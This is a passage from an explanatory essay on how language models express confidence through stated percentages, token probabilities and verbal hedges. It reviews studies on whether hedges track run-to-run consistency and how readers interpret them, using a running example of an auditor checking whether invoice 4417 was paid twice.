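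Changing the substance of the prompt can have more effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, whom Kim and Kang cite, found that a chat model was more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer attributed to the user. An auditor may therefore get different replies about the same payment by asking "How sure are you of your finding?" and "My colleague thinks we paid twice. How likely is that?"

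Using token probabilities instead of stated confidence makes the problem worse. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and calculated the average probability of its tokens after different prompts. The mean was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. The ranking of the answers changed too, and the token probabilities' AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence, which they held fixed, had an AUROC of 0.702, so token probability looked worse than stated confidence after the bare question and better after the original prompt. Most of the shift came from the instruction rather than from where in the prompt the answer began.

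### Are percentages steadier than words?

Verbal hedges probably vary more between runs than stated percentages do, but no published comparison appears to measure both on the same answers. A model can leave out a hedge, whereas a prompt that asks for a percentage normally gets one every time. Neighbouring percentages also mean nearly the same thing. Suppose a model writes "95%" in 60% of runs and "90%" in the other 40%. That choice is as random as the one between the two invoice reports, but its standard deviation is only 0.0245, a tenth of theirs, because the two percentages are 5 points apart instead of 50. GPT-3.5's rerun noise is roughly 0.03, about what such a model would show. A stated percentage may therefore stay nearly constant even when the choice of token varies a lot between runs.

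A model's stated confidence can also stay the same because the model gives the same number for most of its answers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B classify the sentences in SST-2, a standard test of whether a text is positive or negative, and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. They saw similar clustering on three other datasets and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that 91% of Gemini's ratings of its own confidence were 5 on a scale of 1 to 5.

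If a model wrote "95%" after every finding in an audit report, invoice 4417 would get the same number in every rerun, so the run-to-run spread would be zero. But false findings would get that number too, so it wouldn't help anyone choose what to check. Real models aren't quite that bad. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o's confidence also stayed in a narrow band, but within it, a 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop of about 26 points in accuracy. The percentages were nearly useless for comparing models. GPT-3.5 averaged 94% confidence and was right 35% of the time, while OpenAI's o1 averaged 95% confidence and was right 73% of the time.

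Clustering also limits how finely a user can filter answers by confidence. On SST-2, discarding the 23.6% of Qwen's answers with the lowest confidence leaves a set that is 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% requires discarding 39.7%, because the next cut-off removes a whole block of answers that share the same confidence value.

### Averaging over the digits

The printed percentage is the result of a random draw, and the probabilities behind the draw contain more information. Merdjanovska and colleagues use them to replace each printed digit with a weighted average of the digits the model could have written:

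$$\hat{c} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(x_1 = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(x_2 = d)$$

Here $x_1$ is the tens digit, $x_2$ is the units digit, and $P$ is the model's probability for each. Suppose a model is stating its confidence in the double payment, and the tens digit has a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8. After a 9, the units digit has an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. After an 8, it is equally likely to be 5 or 0. The model could print 95, 90, 85 or 80.

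The tens digit contributes 10 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8) = 87. If the run draws a 9, the units digit adds 0.8 × 5 = 4, for a total of 91. If it draws an 8, the units digit adds 2.5, for a total of 89.5. The exact expectation is 90.55. The formula only approximates this value because the software gets the units digit's probabilities only for the tens digit that the model drew. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this error because the exact value would require another calculation for each possible tens digit, and the tens digit affects the total far more than the units digit does.

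The error is harmless in this example because, at a temperature of 1, the model draws 9 and 8 in the right proportions, so the two totals average exactly 90.55 over many runs. The standard deviation between runs falls from 5.7 points for the printed number to 0.7 for the weighted one. The remaining variation comes from the effect of the tens digit on the units digit. Variation in the text before the number would add to it, which doesn't happen here but could matter after a long explanation.

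With Qwen3-32B, the method produced at least 630 distinct values on each of the four datasets, but the printed percentages never took more than 12. The main measure was AUARC (area under the accuracy-rejection curve), which averages a classifier's accuracy as it discards more of its least confident answers. The table gives averages over the four datasets, with compute shown relative to producing the answer alone.

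| Confidence | AUARC | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed percentage | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7× |
| Mean of four sampled percentages | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8× |
| Weighted digits | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7× |

Weighting the digits of one run worked about as well as averaging four runs, with a quarter of the computation. The gain is modest, and the small rise in AUROC suggests that much of it comes from finer cut-offs rather than better detection of wrong answers. On SST-2, a user could now reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%.

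Calibration error barely changed because, by the variance identity, averaging removes the run-to-run spread but not the error of the average. If a model's percentages average 90.55 on claims that are true 70% of the time, the weighted figure will be about 20 points too high in every run.

The method needs a model that writes each digit as a separate token, and it needs token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. It also relies on digits having fixed values that software can average, and a phrase like "I suspect" has no fixed value.

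## Do hedges track how firmly a model holds an answer?

If "I suspect" tracked how firmly the model held an answer, the phrase would appear more often when fresh runs disagree about invoice 4417 than when they all report a double payment. Researchers have tested this on short questions by comparing the wording of a model's answers with how consistently it gives them, and found a weak link that varies considerably with the kind of question.

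### Early tests

The 2024 experiment by Yona and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. They tested five models (three versions of Google's Gemini, plus OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) on PopQA and on Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries. They left out ambiguous questions, took one greedy answer to each of the rest, and sampled 20 more to estimate intrinsic confidence. When the prompt asked only for a one-sentence answer, none of the models hedged, even though their answers to some questions varied a lot. They scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on cMFG, a faithfulness score that weights all levels of intrinsic confidence equally, compared with 0.5 for a model that never hedges.

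Asking the models to hedge had uneven effects. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study, but only 0.59 on Natural Questions. Adding four worked examples to the prompt, two with hedges and two without, brought its PopQA score back down to 0.53 but raised GPT-4's from 0.58 to 0.63. The models also declined to answer about 10% of the time when asked to hedge, compared with 1% before, and the score excludes those replies. A model that attached the same moderate hedge to every answer could score above 0.70. The models hedged some answers that they gave almost every time, and they left out the hedge on some answers that kept changing.

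In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on 16 models and ten datasets, ranging from trivia to maths problems. Without a request to hedge, each model's average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54. They then tried four short prompts asking the models to express uncertainty. With the best prompt for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62, though choosing the best prompt after seeing the scores inflates these averages a little. No single wording worked best for every model. They estimated intrinsic confidence from samples produced by beam search, not from ordinary reruns.

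Some of the low scores probably have little to do with hedging. If a test has answers at every level of confidence and each answer makes one claim, the worst possible cMFG is about 0.25, because an answer with an intrinsic confidence of 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.5. But one model scored 0.08 on a set of maths problems, and two scored 0.00 on a yes/no test of spotting fabricated answers. The most likely explanation is that some of the ten confidence bins were empty, which would also lower the averages.

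Liu and colleagues also correlated average decisiveness with average confidence across datasets and prompts. The correlation was statistically significant for only two of the 16 models. This is limited evidence that hedges fail to track confidence, because a model could hedge the answers it is less confident in within each dataset even if its averages don't correlate across datasets.

The researchers rated decisiveness differently in the two studies, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues tested both methods on 300 answers containing common hedges. Ratings from their own method had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 method.

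### The confidence behind each hedge

Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets to see whether each hedge has a stable meaning for a model, even if readers wouldn't expect that meaning. They asked each model to hedge its answers, with at most one hedge per sentence, and had another model pick out the hedges and merge close variants such as "possible" and "possibly". For each sentence, they sampled 20 more answers to estimate the model's intrinsic confidence. They then averaged the confidence of sentences with the same hedge, treating "no hedge" as its own category and ignoring any hedge that a model used fewer than ten times.

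Within a dataset, these averages predicted intrinsic confidence on new questions fairly well. A new sentence's intrinsic confidence differed from its hedge's average by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the average came from a different dataset, the difference was larger for every model, ranging from 0.12 to 0.29.

The table gives the average intrinsic confidence of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B when it uses each of six hedges in its answers. SimpleQA contains short factual questions chosen to be hard, SciQ contains science exam questions, and WNLI contains yes/no questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The last row gives the estimated share of the variance in intrinsic confidence that is associated with the choice of hedge, assuming the model uses all six equally often.

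| Hedge | SimpleQA | PopQA | SciQ | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| presumably | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| apparently | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| *Variance linked to the hedge* | 5% | 10% | 23% | 60% |

When this model writes "likely", its intrinsic confidence is 0.57 on SimpleQA and 0.96 on SciQ. People typically take the word to mean about 0.7, so it sounds too confident in the SimpleQA answers and too doubtful in the SciQ ones. The kind of question can matter more than the hedge, since the model is more consistent when it writes "possibly" about science than when it writes "probably" about the often obscure subjects in PopQA.

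The small errors within a dataset are therefore less impressive than they look. On PopQA, the intrinsic confidence of these hedged sentences has a standard deviation of about 0.16 around the average for their hedge. If we ignored the hedge and used one average for all six hedges, that would rise only to 0.17. On WNLI it would rise from 0.13 to 0.20, so the hedge predicts confidence much better there. An audit finding such as the double payment combines a yes/no judgement with fact retrieval, and it isn't clear which of these datasets it would resemble.

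The shift between datasets partly follows difficulty. For eight of the 13 models, the average correlation between the confidence behind a hedge and the model's accuracy on the dataset was 0.60 or higher. Liu and Cohan see some promise in this, since a model could use its estimate of a task's difficulty to decide how strongly to hedge. But a model that hedges according to difficulty could use the same hedge for an answer it always repeats and one it keeps changing, if the questions looked equally hard.

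Average confidence also differs little from one hedge to another. Liu and Cohan measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the hedges' averages by their mean. The result, averaged over datasets, ranged from 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. If a model's hedges averaged 0.8, a value of 0.08 would mean a standard deviation of only 0.064 across hedges. The models may simply have had little variation in confidence to express. Liu and Cohan note that confidence on most tasks ranged from 0 to 1, but this doesn't fully rule that out, because a few low values are enough to produce a wide range even if nearly all the rest are close to 1.

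A model's intrinsic confidence in a single answer can be far from the average for the hedge it used. GPT-5 wrote that it was "not completely sure" who wrote the first episode of *Lost*. Its intrinsic confidence in the answer was 0.80, while the average for that hedge was 0.26. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" whether the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade. Its intrinsic confidence was 1.00, while the average for "uncertain" was 0.35.

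The instructions may have caused some of these mismatches. Liu and Cohan describe their prompt as asking for hedges when the model is uncertain, but the prompt they print includes the instruction "provide only your hedged answer", without that condition. Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks is "likely" to be carbon dioxide, even though it named carbon dioxide every time. The same words might be more informative from a model that hedges only when it has a reason to.

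### Whether to hedge and which hedge to use

Liu and Cohan also ranked each model's hedges by the confidence behind them and checked whether the ranking stayed the same across datasets. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order never changed. The order looked fairly stable for most models until they removed the "no hedge" category.

| Model | Rank agreement with "no hedge" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
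| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Agreement fell for 11 of the 13 models, so whether a model hedges at all may be more informative than which hedge it chooses. A reader comparing two invoice reports may learn more from the difference between "was paid twice" and "was probably paid twice" than from the difference between "probably" and "possibly".

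The correlation fell partly because removing an item that always sits at one end of a ranking usually lowers it. The remaining correlation was above zero for every model, so the order of the hedges isn't random. Unhedged sentences don't always have the highest confidence. In GPT-5's answers to SciQ, their average intrinsic confidence was 0.74, compared with 0.81 for "most likely" and 0.89 for "often". This may be because longer unhedged answers contain details that other runs leave out, which the scoring counts as half a contradiction. "Often" is also an odd hedge to include, because in a sentence such as "colder oceans are often more hostile to algae" it is part of the claim.

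### Newer models and reasoning

The newest OpenAI and Google models that Liu and Cohan tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have since been superseded. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hedges had the most stable meanings of any model's, both within and across datasets. But they were also among the hardest to tell apart, and their ranking agreed the least between datasets, at 0.32. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could and otherwise minimized it, so their results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

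Gani and colleagues studied the written reasoning itself. For up to 20 steps in each piece of reasoning, they had the model continue ten times from the same point and measured what share of the continuations were consistent with the original step. They compared this share with how decisive the step sounded. The study covered seven models, including two pairs that differed only in whether they had reasoning training. Reasoning training alone did not make stated certainty more faithful.

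Their results for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, show that wording can be a poor guide to accuracy. On competition maths, the model got 87% of the answers right and the decisiveness of its reasoning averaged 0.75. On Humanity's Last Exam, it got 11% right, but decisiveness fell only to 0.55 and agreement between the continuations fell only from 0.79 to 0.70. The wording was more hesitant on the harder test, but a reader relying on it would still badly underestimate how often the model was wrong.

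### The case for hedging by consistency

Readers mostly want to know what is true, so the idea that a hedge should track a model's consistency needs a justification. Yona and colleagues give the fullest one in their 2026 paper. They start from the claim that models have become more accurate on factual questions mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising what they don't know. A model that can't reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones can avoid errors only by withholding many right answers too.

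In the paper's simulation, cutting errors from 25% to 5% by abstaining means discarding 52% of the right answers. If the model answered all of 100 questions, it would get 75 right and 25 wrong. With abstention, it would get 36 right and 5 wrong, and decline to answer the other 59. The 5% is a share of all the questions, so about 12% of its remaining answers would be wrong. To get that figure down to 5%, the model would have to discard roughly 97% of its right answers, given the simulation's confidence scores.

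Yona and colleagues propose that models hedge uncertain answers instead of withholding them. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers and is well calibrated. Withholding them all avoids 40 errors but loses 60 correct answers. If the model gives all 100 with a suitable hedge, the user gets the 60 correct answers and a warning that any of the 100 could be wrong. On this view, a hallucination is an error that a model states confidently, and a hedged error is a hypothesis that turned out to be false. The hedge only has to indicate whether the model would give the same answer again, not whether the answer is true.

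Hedging does preserve correct answers, but some of the apparent progress comes from the new definition of hallucination. Hedging 40 false answers removes 40 hallucinations under that definition, but the answers are still false, and someone still has to check all 100 answers. Hedges reduce that work only if the answers without them need less checking.

The paper compares a good model to a doctor whom patients trust for distinguishing firm diagnoses from hypotheses. But patients trust firm diagnoses because they usually prove correct, and a doctor who gave the same wrong diagnosis every time wouldn't deserve that trust. A faithful hedge is therefore useful only to the extent that consistent answers are more likely to be correct. Yona and colleagues cite an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks for semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in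 meaning. That is far from perfect, but it would be high enough to make a faithful hedge quite useful.

### Errors that every run repeats

The hardest cases for this argument are false answers that a model gives consistently. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked for them in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They asked the base and post-trained versions of each model 22,267 factual questions and recorded the average probability of the tokens in each answer. The base versions gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with an average probability of at least 0.95, while the post-trained versions gave between 560 and 2,061. Part of the increase came from the chat format of the prompts, but most of it remained for Mistral 7B, which still gave nearly 14 times as many such errors as its base version without that format.

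The researchers then sampled ten more answers to each question that the post-trained models had got wrong with high confidence. For 68.4% of these questions, the model kept giving the same false answer. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, which makes repetition more likely than at a temperature of 1. Even so, many of these answers would have high intrinsic confidence at any ordinary setting, and a perfectly faithful model would state them without hedging.

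Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones, which is barely better than chance. Their counts suggest that this result does not hold for factual questions in general. If it did, readers could learn almost nothing about the truth from faithful hedges. Suppose each model stated an answer flatly when its average token probability was at least 0.95 and hedged it otherwise. The table shows how many of its answers would be wrong.

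| Model | Flat answers wrong, base | Flat answers wrong, post-trained | Hedged answers wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4% | 25% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 26% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 11% | 69% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 3% | 11% | 66% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 23% | 78% |

Readers of the post-trained models' answers would still learn a lot from such a hedge, because hedged answers would be wrong about three to six times as often as flat ones. But the flat answers would be much less reliable than those of the base models, and for three of the five models about a quarter would be false. Token probability is not the same as agreement between runs, so these figures are only a rough guide to what faithful hedging could achieve. Still, they make it hard to believe that confidence has become completely uninformative. The near-chance value of 0.51 would be unsurprising if the researchers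 calculated it mainly from answers they had already selected for high confidence.

Yona and colleagues accept that their proposal can't catch consistent errors. They call these "honest mistakes" and say only more knowledge will fix them. For the invoice report, that could mean giving the model the bank statements as well as the payment records. Their position is coherent, but it leaves the reader exposed to the errors that are hardest to notice, since neither the wording nor a second run would reveal them.

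### Objections from users and from probes

The paper discusses the objection that users may prefer confident answers. Its response is that the proposal covers factual questions and not creative work, and that a model can flag a single date or line of code without cluttering the rest of the answer. An audit report with one of its thirty findings marked would be easy to read. But this response doesn't show that people would choose such a report over one with no hedges, and developers have a commercial reason to care about that choice.

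Another objection is that models may already represent the truth internally, in which case researchers should look for better ways to read it out instead of settling for consistency. Yona and colleagues doubt that a single internal signal of truth covers every obscure fact, and note that methods for detecting truth inside a model have often failed on new kinds of questions. They would still welcome progress on such methods, and they think developers can improve faithful hedging now.

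Progress of that kind would make the paper's definition harder to defend. Suppose a probe could detect that the claim of a double payment was false even though every run reported it. A reader would want the model to write "I suspect" or drop the claim. But under the paper's definition the hedge would be unfaithful, because the model would give the same answer if asked again.

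## What can a reader infer from one hedge?

An auditor who reads "I suspect invoice 4417 was paid twice" normally has only that one report. The hedge is at best a weak sign of how consistently the model would repeat the claim. What the auditor can infer about the payment depends partly on how they interpret "I suspect" and partly on how much more often the model hedges false claims than true ones.

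### From words to probabilities

Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider of the University of Illinois asked social media contacts to give a percentage for each of 17 probability phrases (*Perception of Probability Words*, 2019). Most of the 123 people who replied were undergraduates. The table shows some of their answers.

| Phrase | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–98% |
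| Highly likely | 90% | 80–95% |
| We believe | 75% | 65–85% |
| Likely | 70% | 65–75% |
| Probably | 70% | 60–75% |
| About even | 50% | 50% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 10–30% |

A quarter of the respondents put "probably" at 60% or lower, and another quarter put it at 75% or higher. The list did not include "I suspect". The closest phrase was "we believe", which also presents the claim as the speaker's opinion. It had the widest spread of any phrase for something more likely than not. Adam Kucharski ran a larger online quiz with 19 phrases and more than 5,000 participants. He reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that people can interpret the same words very differently.

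An official scale for probability words doesn't necessarily help. Fagen-Ulmschneider recounts that Sherman Kent of the CIA proposed one in 1964, in which "probable" meant 63% to 87%. In a later study, 23 NATO officers who knew Kent's scale didn't follow it when they gave percentages for sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia". Mandel and Irwin (2021, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*) found in an experiment with 1,202 people that readers kept closer to an agreed scale when they saw a number, alone or beside the phrase, than when they saw the phrase alone.

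Interpretations of a phrase like "probably" vary considerably more between people than they do for one person over time. *Consistency in interpretation of probabilistic phrases* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1985) was among the few early studies to separate these two kinds of variation. For example, an auditor who reads "probably" as 60% this month will most likely read it much the same way next month, while a colleague may consistently read it as 75%.

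Even for one person, a phrase covers a range. In a review of this research, *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (1995), Budescu and Wallsten describe experiments in which people saw pairs of probabilities, drawn as spinners, and judged which fitted a phrase better and by how much. From these judgements the researchers calculated a membership function $\mu(p)$, which is 1 if the probability $p$ fits the phrase perfectly and 0 if it doesn't fit at all. One way to reduce the function to a single number is a weighted average:

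$$W = \frac{\sum_p p\,\mu(p)}{\sum_p \mu(p)}$$

Suppose an auditor thinks 0.6 fits "I suspect" perfectly, 0.4 fits half as well and 0.8 a quarter as well. Then $W$ is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 1.75, or about 0.57. A decisiveness score is a single number like this, so it doesn't show that the auditor would also accept 0.4.

Budescu and Wallsten assume that people keep the whole range in mind until a task forces them to narrow it. In their words, "one can have imprecise opinions, but one cannot take imprecise actions." The auditor, for example, must eventually decide whether to demand a refund.

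### When the answer contains no hedge

"Invoice 4417 was paid twice" gives no probability, so readers have to supply their own. They seem to attribute more confidence to machines than to people. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming had 113 people watch another agent choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The agent never stated its confidence. After each choice, the participants rated how confident it had seemed, from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 54 when participants believed the agent was a robot and 46 when they believed it was a person, although the same procedure, based on real people's performance, generated both agents' choices and response times.

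The difference also appeared when the agents compared the populations of countries, but it shrank when they judged emotions in faces. Another experiment suggests that past accuracy is a cause. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. When the algorithms later became equally accurate, participants still attributed more confidence to the one that had done better before. An auditor who has seen a model do well may therefore read more confidence into its next unhedged statement. The agents in these experiments only made choices, so applying the result to written reports is an extrapolation.

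Readers of real model answers also struggle to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 122 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, these estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. Readers therefore got little of the information that the models' probabilities contained about which answers were wrong.

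### How readers respond to a hedge

Small changes in wording can greatly change how much readers rely on a claim. In the reliance experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the 25 participants relied on "I'm sure it's" 88% of the time, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68%, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4%. The gap between "fairly" and "pretty" is only four people, but the gap between the strongest and weakest phrases is far too large to be due to chance.

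Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on a harder task. They asked 404 people eight yes/no medical questions. All but a control group of 114 also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong. One group saw only answers without hedges. For two other groups, half the answers opened with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". One group's hedges were in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other's were impersonal, such as "It's unclear, but it seems". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

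People who saw only unhedged answers agreed with the system 80.9% of the time. Agreement was significantly lower among people who saw first-person hedges (74.8%) but not among those who saw impersonal ones (77.6%). Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have the stronger effect. Within the groups, however, the drop in agreement from unhedged to hedged answers was significant for impersonal hedges (84.7% to 70.9%) but not for first-person ones (79.5% to 73.4%). It would therefore be premature to assume that "I suspect" makes readers more cautious than "it appears".

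Hedges led more people to check. In the first-person group, 34% said they had based their answer partly on their own internet search when the system hedged, compared with 23% when it didn't. Whether this caution helped depended on whether the system was right. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

| Type of hedge | System right, flat → hedged | System wrong, flat → hedged |
|---|---|---|
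| First-person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

Hedging helped some people avoid mistakes when the system was wrong but led others to make mistakes when it was right. It helped more than it hurt because the system was wrong half the time. If people responded the same way to a system that was right 80% of the time, hedging an answer at random would lower their accuracy by about 0.7 points with first-person hedges and 6 points with impersonal ones. These estimates are rough because the breakdown was exploratory and people might respond differently to a more accurate system.

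The researchers in this experiment chose at random which questions would get a hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right. Yet when they asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 said it had trouble with the particular question, for example because it had found conflicting answers. Ten others thought the question was inherently hard, and a few suspected the system was trying to seem human or avoid liability. Readers naturally look for a reason behind a hedge, and this experiment shows that they often find one even when the hedge was placed at random.

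Steyvers and colleagues also varied the certainty of the wording, with another 179 people. They had the models explain the same answer while claiming to be "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of it. For each question, different participants saw different versions. With all three models, people thought the answer was less likely to be correct when the wording was less certain. The data were over 100 times more probable if the wording mattered than if it didn't. The longer versions sometimes gave new reasons for doubt as well as a hedge, but the shortest ones contained only the answer and the stated certainty.

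People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer with a hedge, but the extra text didn't help them spot wrong answers. If "I suspect" leads the model to add a sentence about the missing invoice number, the longer text may restore some of the confidence lost to the hedge and reduce the difference in how much readers trust the invoice reports. An auditor could at least check that sentence, whereas Steyvers' participants mostly lacked the knowledge to judge the explanations.

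The same data show how better hedges might help readers. The researchers kept only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's token probabilities, with "not sure" for low confidence and "sure" for high. In that subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, however, participants' own answers were no more accurate, since they could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one.

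### First impressions and the truth

The largest of these experiments found much smaller effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Half the answers were wrong. Some screenshots had no indicator of reliability, and others had only source icons. The rest indicated high or low confidence with a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase accompanied by sources.

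People rated answers with a high-confidence sign 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those with a low-confidence sign 3.62, a small difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. They also rated correct answers 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The sign had no connection with whether an answer was correct, yet it influenced ratings about as much as correctness did, mainly because people were poor at recognising correct answers.

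The researchers then told participants whether the answer was correct. After that, trust depended overwhelmingly on correctness, and the type of indicator no longer mattered. Trust did fall further among people who had seen a high-confidence sign, by 0.57 points on average compared with 0.41 for a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues connect this with a harsher reaction to confident mistakes. A simpler explanation could be that confident signs raised trust at the start, so people who saw them had more trust to lose.

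For the auditor, the first impression matters more than the final one, because the letter to the supplier may go out before anyone learns the truth. In a separate survey of 1,000 users by Warren and colleagues, 72% considered it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about financial planning and decisions. But few of them regularly asked for a confidence rating, which was one of their least common ways of checking an answer, and only 14 said they always verified what a chatbot told them.

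People also disagree on what "confidence" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so users didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

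### Calculating what a hedge is worth

Suppose that 80% of a model's claims are true, and that it hedges 35% of its true claims and 60% of its false ones. These rates are invented. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a hedged claim is true:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{hedge}) = \frac{0.35 \times 0.8}{0.35 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.28}{0.40} = 0.70$$

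Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. It hedges 28 of the true claims and 12 of the false ones, so 28 of the 40 hedged claims are true, or 70%. Of the 60 unhedged claims, 52 are true, or about 87%.

Suppose 80% of the model's claims are true and it hedges 40% of its claims at random. Then 80% of the hedged claims and 80% of the unhedged claims would be true, and the reader could infer nothing from the wording. A hedge is informative only if those two rates differ, and they can differ even if the model still hedges 40% of its claims overall.

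| Claims that are true | True claims hedged | False claims hedged | Hedged claim is true | Flat claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 35% | 60% | 70% | 87% |
| 80% | 40% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 35% | 60% | 92% | 97% |
| 50% | 35% | 60% | 37% | 62% |

The hedges in the top row predict whether a claim is true with an AUROC of 0.625. Those in the third row have an AUROC of 0.80, which is within the range that Yona and colleagues found for models' confidence signals. A model whose wording conveyed all the information in such a signal could therefore produce hedges about as useful as those in the third row, but the hedges models actually produce may well be less informative than their other signals.

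The bottom two rows show that when two models have the same hedging habits, a hedged claim from the one that is right 95% of the time is far more likely to be true than a flat claim from the one that is right half the time. A reader therefore learns more from the model's usual accuracy on this kind of task than from a single "I suspect."

Most readers know neither the model's accuracy nor its hedging rates, so they rely on the ordinary meaning of the words. With the rates in the top row, a reader who takes "probably" to mean 70% would happen to be exactly right, but one who treats flat statements as certain would be wrong about one in eight of them.

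### Two readers of the same evidence

With the same rates, two colleagues who run the model separately will get different wordings for about 46% of the claims that both reports make. For invoice 4417, one colleague sees only the flat version and the other sees only the hedged one. The first can reasonably put the chance of a double payment at 87%, and the second at 70%.

That difference can change what they do. Suppose that wrongly accusing the supplier would do three times as much harm as a justified refund demand would do good. Demanding the refund straight away is then worthwhile only if the chance of a double payment is above 75%. The first colleague would demand the refund, and the second would look for the bank statement. If the hedges were random, both colleagues should put the probability at 80%, and the second would have no good reason to hold back.

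If the bank statement takes five minutes to find, they should both look at it, because a 13% chance of a false accusation justifies the effort. Hedges are more useful when there is too much to check. In a report with 30 findings, these rates would produce about 12 hedged findings, of which 3.6 would be false on average, and 18 flat ones, of which 2.4 would be false. An auditor with time for 12 checks would catch 60% of the errors by choosing the hedged findings, compared with 40% by choosing at random. But a colleague with another run would have a somewhat different list of hedged findings.

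None of these experiments showed people real reruns of the same prompt. Kim and colleagues came closest, because their participants saw the same medical answer with or without a hedge, but the researchers added the hedges themselves. Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to sound more or less sure. The results make it likely that the two invoice reports would lead some readers to act differently. They don't show how many, because the hedges that sampling produces may be subtler than "I'm not sure".

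An auditor who follows up every finding could measure how informative a particular model's hedges are by comparing how often its hedged and flat claims turn out to be true. If 70% of the hedged claims and 87% of the flat claims were true, the auditor would need to check about 200 findings to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

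## What does asking the same question again reveal?

An auditor whose only report says "I suspect invoice 4417 was paid twice" can ask the model the same question several more times to see how often it reports the double payment and how often it hedges. The auditor should count these separately, because a model can make the same claim in every run but state it as fact in some and as suspicion in others.

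### How to run the test

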